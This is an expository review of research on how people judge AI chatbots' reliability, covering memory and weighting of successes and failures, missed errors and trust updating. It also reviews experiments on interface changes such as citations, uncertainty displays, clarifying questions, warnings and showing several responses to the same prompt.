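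A user's estimate is also less accurate if they need the model to be right every time. The researchers arranged the questions in groups of four that differed only in details, such as names or layout, and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on every one of four tries. The top five models averaged 85.8%. If all 16 attempts had been independent, the average would have been only about 60%, so the failures were concentrated in certain questions. But a model often failed on one question in a group and solved the other three every time, so even success on a nearly identical task doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

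Smaller and faster models fall further below the accuracy that projection would lead people to expect. On single tries, GPT-6 Luna got 74.8% of the elementary questions right and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 68.7%. A user who sees one of these models solve a hard problem and then expects it to get 91% of elementary questions right would be about as wrong as the user in the worked example.

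## Whether people remember a model's successes better than its failures

Someone who has used a model for months can judge it by many successes and failures rather than by one hard problem, but only by those they noticed and still remember. They may well remember when the model found the flaw in a long contract and forget the five times it got a date wrong. If most people remember results this way, they will trust models too much.

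Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people remember a chatbot's successes better than its failures. Research on older automated aids mostly suggests the opposite, with failures lowering people's trust more than successes raise it, and people often underestimating how reliable an imperfect aid is. But the researchers in those studies usually told people after each attempt whether the aid had been right. Chatbot users mostly have to work that out for themselves, and the errors they miss may inflate their trust more than the errors they forget.

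### Noticing, retaining and weighing

A result can affect a user's estimate of a model's reliability only if the user notices whether the output was right, remembers the result, and gives it some weight when judging the model later. The table shows what happens when these steps go wrong for a model that gets 70 of 100 tasks right.

| What the user does | Successes counted | Failures counted | Estimate |
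| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices and remembers everything | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Forgets 80% of successes and 80% of failures | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Recalls 60% of successes and 30% of failures | 42 | 9 | 82% |
| Misses 40% of errors, remembers everything | 82 | 18 | 82% |
| Remembers everything, gives failures half weight | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| Recalls 30% of successes and 60% of failures | 21 | 18 | 54% |
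| Misses 40% of errors, gives the rest double weight | 82 | 36 | 69% |

Forgetting does no harm on average if it affects successes and failures equally, though an estimate based on fewer results will be less precise.

Three users reach the same estimate of 82% for different reasons. One has a selective memory, one misses some errors, and one remembers everything but discounts failures, which has the same effect as excusing half of them as bad prompting. So researchers can't tell from an inflated estimate alone which step went wrong. An accurate estimate doesn't rule out bias either, since the user in the last row misses many errors but overreacts to the ones they catch, and ends up less than a percentage point from the truth.

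A longer version of the formula for excused failures covers all of these cases. As before, *p* is the true success rate. Let *d* be the share of errors that the user notices. The user then counts *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) as successes and *F* = (1 − *p*)*d* as failures. Let *k* be how much a noticed failure counts in the end compared with a success, taking memory and weight together. The estimate is:

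*S* / (*S* + *kF*)

Selective memory and unequal weighing both affect *k*, so a researcher who knew exactly which errors a user had noticed would still have to test the user's memory to tell them apart.

As with excused failures, the effect on the estimate shrinks as models improve. But even with a very reliable model, a user who notices every error and has a *k* of 0.5 will expect only about half as many errors as the model makes.

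### Errors that pass for successes

A user who misses an error in a model's output remembers that output as a success, and even a perfect memory would not correct the mistake.

People who trust chatbots more seem to miss more of their errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Familiarity was also associated with lower accuracy when the answer was wrong. Trusting users could miss errors, count them as successes and then trust the chatbot even more. But these findings are correlations, and showing that this happens would take a study that follows people over time.

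People don't accept everything a system tells them, however. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants got advice on manoeuvres from an automated system called Caskade. They followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they must have caught some of the errors. They may have suspected other errors and followed the advice anyway.

Users probably miss more errors on hard tasks than on easy ones. In a review of earlier work, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, report that an aid's failures on easy tasks damage trust more because people notice them more readily. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, and its user catches 90% of the errors on easy tasks but only 40% of those on hard tasks. The user will see a success rate of 91% on easy tasks and 84% on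 hard ones. Of every 84 successes the user remembers on hard tasks, 24 were failures they missed. The user would seem to remember successes on hard tasks too well, even though nothing is wrong with their memory.

### Why a failure moves trust more than a success

When people do learn that an aid was wrong, their trust drops sharply. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw a computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the computer, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

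| Participant's first choice | Computer | Final choice | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In the two comparisons where only the computer's advice differed, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success.

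A fair judge who expects a model to succeed would also react more strongly to failures than to successes, so this reaction doesn't by itself show that people give failures too much weight. Suppose someone estimates that a model succeeds 75% of the time, and moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward 100% after a success or toward 0% after a failure. A success raises the estimate by 2.5 points and a failure lowers it by 7.5. The failure has three times the effect only because it is further from what the person expected, and the ratio grows as the estimate rises.

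A trust rating on a sliding scale isn't a probability, so the match with a fair judge could be a coincidence. How much a fair judge's trust changes after a success or failure should also depend on how reliable the aid is. Yang and colleagues found no significant sign of this, though they had only 75 people for three levels of reliability. Still, a steep drop in trust after a failure is only weak evidence that people overweight failures.

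Other results in the table are harder to explain as fair judgment. Participants lost less trust over bad advice when they got the right answer anyway, although the advice was just as bad. They also gained more trust from good advice when their own first choice had been wrong. So people may give a model extra credit for succeeding where they would have failed. These changes in trust happened within moments of each result, so they had little to do with long-term memory.

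People's final estimates of reliability are better evidence than any single step in forming them. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people underestimated the reliability of an imperfect aid. One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so errors make an outsized impression.

They also describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who told people running a simulated warehouse that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. It was 75% reliable for everyone. People who had been told 60% underestimated its reliability, perhaps because their initial estimates were too low. But those who had been told the correct figure also underestimated it, even after using the aid and seeing it perform as described. Only the group that had been told 90% gave estimates close to 75%.

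These results are evidence against the idea that people generally remember an aid's successes better than its failures, but they may not apply to chatbots. People who expect a warehouse system to be perfect may expect a chatbot to make things up occasionally, and would be less shocked when it does.

### A running estimate instead of a store of memories

Selective memory would inflate trust only if people judge a model by recalling its past results. They might instead keep a rough running estimate and adjust it after each result. Forgetting a failure a month later would then leave the estimate unchanged, because the failure would already have lowered it.

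Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared these possibilities using data from three earlier experiments. Students classified ships on a map with advice from an automated aid. After each ship, they saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. They did this 120 or 160 times. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it dropped from 90% to 30% and later recovered.

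The students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent result had a large effect. To explain this pattern, Strickland and colleagues fitted seven models of learning, and one with no learning, to the estimates of each of 240 students.

One of these models, the delta rule, works like the fair judge described above:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

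The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *α* is the learning rate. The model that did best overall, the two-kernel delta rule, keeps two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. It normally outputs the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

The table shows how this works for someone who starts at 80%, with a slow learning rate of 0.03, a fast one of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points. These are the average values for one group of students.

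| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| After a failure | 78% | 52% | 26 points | 78% |
| After another failure | 75% | 34% | 41 points | 34% |
| After a success | 76% | 57% | 19 points | 76% |

Users' reported estimates of a model's reliability fall sharply after two failures in a row, and one success restores most of the drop. On this account, the opinion a user gives could depend heavily on how well the model worked that day.

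Both delta rules treat successes and failures alike, and they describe the students' estimates reasonably well without assuming selective memory. Models in which people sample a few past results from memory did worse overall, though they fitted some students best. But none of the models had separate learning rates for successes and failures, so the comparison can't rule out a bias towards either.

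The students also differed a great deal. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one model, the version with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. Some of these students may not have been trying.

Asking the students for an estimate after every ship may have encouraged them to keep a running one. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year has probably never estimated how often it gets spreadsheet formulas right. If asked by a colleague, the user may have to think of examples, and selective memory could distort the answer. The experiments also can't show how people learn about hard and easy tasks, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features.

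First impressions can matter more than recent results. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, with help from an automated assistant and feedback after each trial. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Both groups therefore saw about 225 right answers and 75 wrong ones, but in opposite orders.

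The group that started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of recent results on the students' estimates. The findings may differ because Holland and Neyedli asked how strongly people agreed that they could trust the system, which is vaguer than asking for the probability that its next answer will be right. If their finding carries over to chatbots, a user whose first few tasks went well could keep a high opinion of a model that later did badly, even while remembering its failures.

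### What people remember afterwards

The closest thing to a memory test is an exit survey in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants used an AI assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two, then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often it had said something wrong. The averages were 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one. Participants had also adjusted over four introductory trials. The helpful assistant's success rate in changing the minds of people who disagreed with it rose from 80% to 95%, while the unhelpful assistant's fell from 56% to 35%.

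So these people hadn't forgotten the failures by the end of the experiment. But there is no correct value to compare a rating of 5.6 out of 7 with, so it could still be too low. The survey also came soon after the results, whereas people judge their own chatbots from weeks or months of use.

A longer delay does affect what people remember about working with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each idea. They did some of this alone and some with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether each idea and each sentence came from them or from work with the AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

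| How they had worked | Source of the idea | Source of the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they usually remembered the idea as their own, which made them less accurate than random guessing. They were also more likely to forget the work altogether if the AI had done it. They recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone and 88% of those where the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence.

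This kind of mistake could raise or lower trust in a model. When users remember a model's idea as their own, they stop counting it among the model's successes if it was good, or its failures if it was bad. If people are more likely to claim the good ideas, they will underrate the model. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because the ideas weren't right or wrong, and Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remembered the source of the ideas, not their quality. It does show that people can lose track of what a chatbot contributed within a week.

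### Impressions that don't follow results

People's opinions of a model can diverge from its results within a single session. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced the model, but for two thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were using. Everyone then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

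Before and after these tasks, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was and, separately, how intelligent it seemed. Changes in these two ratings were not significantly correlated with the quality of the work (−0.01 and 0.11). They correlated more strongly with whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much more confident the person had become in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

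The participants may have given too much weight to how the session felt and too little to what it produced, or they may not have known how good their work was, since nobody told them. Noise in the quality scores could also have hidden a real connection. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Finding a model useful or intelligent is also different from estimating how often it will be right.

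The web page influenced people more clearly. Those who had read about a stronger model rated theirs as more intelligent from the start than those who had read about a weaker one. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. As in the experiment with the orange and blue images, people's initial beliefs still affected their judgment at the end, and they hadn't had time to forget much in between.

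### Remembered time savings

The best-known case of people misjudging their own experience with AI concerns speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The study randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When they used AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

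| | Effect of allowing AI on the time tasks took |
| --- | --- |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers were already optimistic before they started, and their experience lowered their estimate slightly. Selective memory therefore needn't have created their optimism, though it may have helped to sustain it.

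A larger experiment found the same optimism in people who had not done the tasks and so could not be misremembering them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people how long they would need for short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, with and without AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but people working with AI took almost a minute longer than the first group had predicted.

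The people making predictions could still have been relying on overly favorable memories of using AI for other things. If so, we might expect heavier users to make larger errors, but Yu and colleagues found no link between error size and how often people used AI. Working with AI felt easier even when it wasn't faster, so they suggest instead that people may mistake saved effort for saved time.

Newer tools have probably made the programmers' optimism more accurate, at least about whether AI saves time. METR (2026), the AI research organisation behind the study of 16 programmers, reported in February on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. But 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left out tasks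 they didn't want to do without AI, so the true savings were probably larger.

People's estimates have grown too. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that such answers may be too high. Its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study.

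How much time a model saves depends on more than its reliability. A model that writes correct code only half the time can still save hours if a test catches each failure in seconds, while one that is always right can waste time if explaining the task takes longer than doing it. So a programmer could be badly wrong about how much time AI saves and still have an accurate idea of how often its code works. These studies show that people can misjudge an experience they have just had, but not that they remember a model's successes better than its failures.

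### Whether hard successes stick in the memory

People react strongly to failures they know about, so it seems unlikely that they remember every kind of success better than failure. They may still remember successes on hard tasks especially well, and the effect on trust would depend on why they do.

One possible reason is surprise. People remember a model solving a problem they couldn't solve, and they also remember one failing to count the chairs in a photograph. The next table is for a hypothetical user who recalls 60% of surprising results (successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones) and 30% of all others.

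| | What happened | What the user recalls | True rate | Rate from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy tasks | 90 right, 10 wrong | 27 right, 6 wrong | 90% | 82% |
| 100 hard tasks | 50 right, 50 wrong | 30 right, 15 wrong | 50% | 67% |
| All tasks | 140 right, 60 wrong | 57 right, 21 wrong | 70% | 73% |

This user's overall estimate is only three points too high. The more serious error is that they now see a gap of 15 points between easy and hard tasks when the true gap is 40, so they will rely on the model too much for hard tasks and too little for easy ones.

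If the user instead recalls 60% of hard successes and 30% of everything else, the overall estimate rises to 76% and the estimate for easy tasks is correct. So even remembering hard successes much better than other results wouldn't by itself make this user overconfident about easy tasks. The user would also have to treat success on a hard task as evidence about easy ones, which people can do even if they remember every result.

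### An experiment to separate the three steps

No published experiment appears to measure how well people recall a chatbot's successes and failures on easy and hard tasks. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could show people a real model's recorded answers to 20 tasks that people find easy and 20 that people find hard, choosing the answers so that 14 in each group are right. Keeping the success rates equal would prevent a real difference in the model's performance from being mistaken for a difference in people's memory.

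Participants would mark each answer as right or wrong, which would show how many errors they notice. After marking each answer, half of them would learn whether it was actually right. This group would have no undetected errors, so any remaining bias would have to come from how they remember or weigh the model's successes and failures. At the end of the session, some participants would estimate how many of 100 similar tasks the model would get right, with separate figures for easy and hard tasks. Others would give their first estimate a week later, so that an earlier estimate couldn't influence it.

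After a week, everyone would also take a memory test with the old tasks mixed with new ones. They would say which tasks they recognised and whether the model had got each one right. The new tasks are needed because people guess. Someone who thinks highly of the model will probably say that it got a half-forgotten task right, and that guess would look like a better memory for successes. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) is a partial precedent. Its participants played six games with advice from several AI systems and said after each game where they thought each adviser had been wrong.

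If people end up with inflated estimates, the results should show why:

| Cause | Marks given at the time | Memory after a week | Estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed errors | Too many answers marked right | Equally good for noticed successes and failures | Too high from the start |
| Selective memory | Accurate | Better for successes | Accurate at first, too high after a week |
| Unequal weighing | Accurate | Equally good for both | Too high from the start, and higher than the remembered results would justify |

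If people instead kept a running estimate of a model's reliability, their memories of single results would fade over the week, perhaps unevenly, but their estimates would hardly change.

Testing 200 people after a week would give the researchers 1,200 answers about failures on hard tasks and 2,800 about successes. That should be enough to detect a difference in memory of about five percentage points on hard tasks, or a somewhat larger one if people vary a lot. Finding out whether the difference is larger for hard tasks than for easy ones would take more people.

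The researchers should also include a group whose model fails on 14 of the 20 tasks in each half. When a model is usually right, people may remember its failures simply because they are rare. If so, the few errors that users notice may become more memorable as models improve.

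## Which interface changes improve reliance

A user who misses a model's errors counts them as successes. An interface can make those errors easier to see or try to make the user more cautious in general. In trials so far, most such changes either led people to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, or lowered their stated trust without changing their behavior.

A change improves reliance if people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, or fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Three experiments report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested displays of the model's uncertainty. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)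 tested an assistant that asks questions before it answers. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers accepted without the change and then with it.

| Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources added to a bare answer | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Explanation added to a bare answer | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Uncertainty shown for the whole answer | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
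| Uncertainty shown for each reasoning step | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
| Uncertainty shown for each word | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Clarifying questions before the answer | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% |

Only sources improved both figures. The experiments used different tasks, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size, and several of the differences in the uncertainty rows could be due to chance. The experiments mainly measured acceptance, confidence and trust, not people's estimates of how often the model is right.

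### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are meant to help users catch errors by giving them something to check an answer against. Kim and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight trivia questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers generated the text with GPT-4o and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which.

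Adding sources to a bare answer cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points. Acceptance of right answers rose by 6 points, which was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was significant. Participants still answered only 53% of the questions correctly when Theta added sources, compared with 45% when it gave a bare answer and the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants would have believed many of the wrong answers even if Theta had not given them.

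Most chatbots explain their answers, so the more realistic test is to add sources to an answer that already has an explanation. Adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 77% and barely changed acceptance of right ones, from 78% to 80%.

The gain might have been larger if more people had opened the links, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who chose to check may have been more careful anyway. Even they accepted the wrong answer more often than not, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

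Sources also made people more confident when they shouldn't have been. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding links to sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

Seymour and colleagues found a likely reason in their interviews with Copilot users. Citations eased worries about made-up answers whichever website they linked to, even among the many people who didn't open them. One participant explained, "I don't want to spend more time on it." The participant who asked about thyme and got a link to an unrelated training course began to doubt the answer, but still called its claims correct because they sounded logical. Seymour and colleagues point out that a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in its main text. A user who treats the link as proof loses a chance to catch the error.

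One proposed change is a button that sends the user's prompt to an ordinary search engine. Another is to show search results next to the answer. Either would make checking easier, but both are untested, and the search may return the same page that the model's error came from.

Contradictions in an explanation may help people notice that an answer is wrong. In the experiment with Theta, one response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, so people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons.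 But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment that varied consistency on purpose, and participants also relied less on inconsistent responses.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an interface could search for contradictions and highlight them. Anyone adopting this proposal should first test it on right answers too. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from the experiment how many right answers people would reject because of a mistake in a supporting detail.

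In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues also suggested follow-up prompts to 16 people using ChatGPT. Participants answered three questions, then went through them again with suggestions such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study is too small to show that such prompts don't help, but it does show that prompting more can make people surer of an answer without improving it.

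### Showing how unsure the model is

A display of uncertainty is meant to help people tell which answers, or which parts of an answer, are likely to be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. They were split evenly among four versions:

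- The answer alone.
- The answer with one percentage for its overall uncertainty, which the researchers had prompted the model to supply.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- The answer with words shaded red according to how improbable the model had found them.

Shading words to point out doubtful passages raised overall acceptance of the model's answers from 67% to 73%. People showed no sign of getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

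The diagram didn't change how often people accepted answers, but people who saw it clicked links and searched the web less than those who saw the plain answer. Their odds of clicking a link on any given question were less than half as high. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But the accuracy of people's judgments didn't differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

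Participants' confidence in the model's answers didn't change significantly either. Their confidence in their own answers fell slightly, from 4.25 out of 5 with the plain answer to 4.09 with the single percentage and 3.96 with the diagram.

These displays can only be as useful as the numbers in them. Models often report high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases because real products would have them. Shading words can also mislead, because a word can be improbable without being false. If a model splits its probability between "Queens" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, the display would shade a correct answer red, but it would not shade a falsehood the model had learned thoroughly.

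Better uncertainty estimates might produce better results. The trial also can't show which level of detail is best, because each display calculated uncertainty differently. Plain wording may work better than any of these displays. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

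### Matching each claim to its evidence

When a model's answer links to a whole paper, the reader has to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that instead splits the answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It also marks claims that have no support and lists relevant points that the answer left out, which are especially hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to check.

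In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA researchers edited two short texts that Google's Gemini had written about plans for exploring Mars. One text compared four papers and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Each researcher edited one text with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence.

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
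| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations and usability dropped significantly, but there was no significant change in how much people edited the drafts or in their confidence.

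Time pressure may explain much of this. Participants had a target of about 20 minutes per text, the system was slow, and over half mentioned the time limit as a problem. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Someone who doubts a paragraph still needs time to check it against the paper and rewrite it.

The measure of reliance is also crude because it counts changed words. It can't distinguish a correction from a change of style, and someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would appear to rely on the draft completely. With 26 participants, the trial could have missed a modest change in reliance. The trial does show that a fall in trust is poor evidence that people are using a model more carefully.

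### Questions before the answer

Clarifying questions instead address failures caused by missing details in the prompt. If an assistant asks for those details, the user doesn't have to guess which wording will work. Zheng and colleagues studied how carefully people check the answer afterwards.

The study's 180 participants each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York, and each decision had three firm requirements. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, which the recommendation took into account. In both groups, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, a recommendation might include a lock that would take two weeks to install when the instructions allowed one week.

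People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, while the other group spent 81. They also felt better understood and were more satisfied. Their stated trust in the assistant was no higher, so the change in their behaviour would not have shown up in a survey about trust.

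The effect was strongest on topics the assistant had asked about. People in the group that answered questions accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the error was on one of these topics and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who sees that the recommendation reflects their preference for installing the lock themselves may assume that the assistant also got the installation date right.

The questions also raised acceptance of recommendations that met every requirement, from 61% to 76%. This is probably a real benefit, because those recommendations fitted people's preferences better. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of getting a more personal recommendation.

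The experiment kept the number of errors fixed, but in ordinary use clarifying questions should also prevent some errors. People accepted 52% of flawed recommendations with the questions and 39% without them, so the questions would have to reduce the number of flawed recommendations by a quarter to keep the total accepted from rising. Whether they do will depend on the assistant and the task.

At the end, Zheng and colleagues pointed out each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they said they had noticed the error, 90% when they said they had suspected a problem but couldn't identify it, and 92% when they said they had noticed nothing. These answers rely on memory and hindsight, but they suggest that a vague suspicion did little to stop people from keeping a faulty paragraph.

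### Specific warnings

This is a problem for warnings, which mostly create vague suspicion. The line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window is meant to correct overconfidence in general, but readers can't tell from it which answers to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning with 500 American adults, 116 of whom saw only the standard line. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then read five health conversations with ChatGPT and answered questions about their trust in such tools.

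Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models work, and why this leads to errors, had no clear effect on trust. People who knew less about AI trusted it more initially, and the cards had a larger effect on them.

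The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but not for companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle.

People's average confidence about deciding when to use a chatbot was not significantly different with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would raise it. This may not be a failure, since a person who has just learned about several new risks could reasonably feel less sure.

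The larger gap is that nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer that might be wrong. Lower trust after reading the cards could therefore mean that people would accept fewer errors, reject more good advice, or behave no differently, as with PaperTrail. Presenting an AI as a black box, by contrast, did change which tasks people gave it. Participants also had to rate each card's importance and write down their thoughts, which makes the cards more like a short lesson than a warning label.

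A warning might work better if it appeared only when someone seemed to be relying on the model too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chatbot with planted errors. The people who let more of the errors into their work tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole passages. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it anyway. Liu and colleagues propose that software could detect such behaviour and step in. This is still a proposal, and the software would need to distinguish careless copying from copying by someone who has checked the answer.

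### Several answers to the same prompt

None of these changes addresses the belief that the same prompt always gets the same answer. An interface could address it by sending the prompt several times in separate conversations and showing the responses side by side. Google's Bard could show three responses at once.

If a model has an independent 70% chance of success on each run, five reruns will include at least one failure 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A user who would otherwise have seen one good answer will probably see that the model can also get the task wrong. But rerunning can't reveal an error the model makes every time. The table compares three models that are all right 70% of the time overall. It assumes yes-or-no questions, so all wrong answers to a question are the same.

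| How the model reaches 70% | Five reruns disagree | Answer is right when all five agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% chance on every question | 83% of questions | 99% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on 20%, right half the time on 20% | 19% of questions | 75% |
| Always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on 30% | Never | 70% |

Agreement is excellent evidence that the answer is right in the first case and no evidence in the last. Real models fall somewhere in between, as the repeated runs of desktop agents showed, and users can't easily tell where. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of two conflicting answers to a factual question must be wrong.

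Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried this display with 19 university students and staff. Each person considered one question and saw three versions in turn: one response from GPT-4, ten responses, and ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The display had no significant effect on questionnaire scores for trust, mental effort or how human the model seemed. With so few people and four different questions, the trial could easily have missed an effect, and it didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

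The interviews show the display's promise and its main danger. One person who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another saw ten matching answers about the density of Jupiter, which happened to be right, and said that with such agreement "I wouldn't even check Google". A third took the differences between responses as a sign of how much the model knew.

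A user who goes with the majority of responses can be wrong, as the logic puzzle shows. It describes three women and asks which has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. In the published example, eight of the ten responses began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family.

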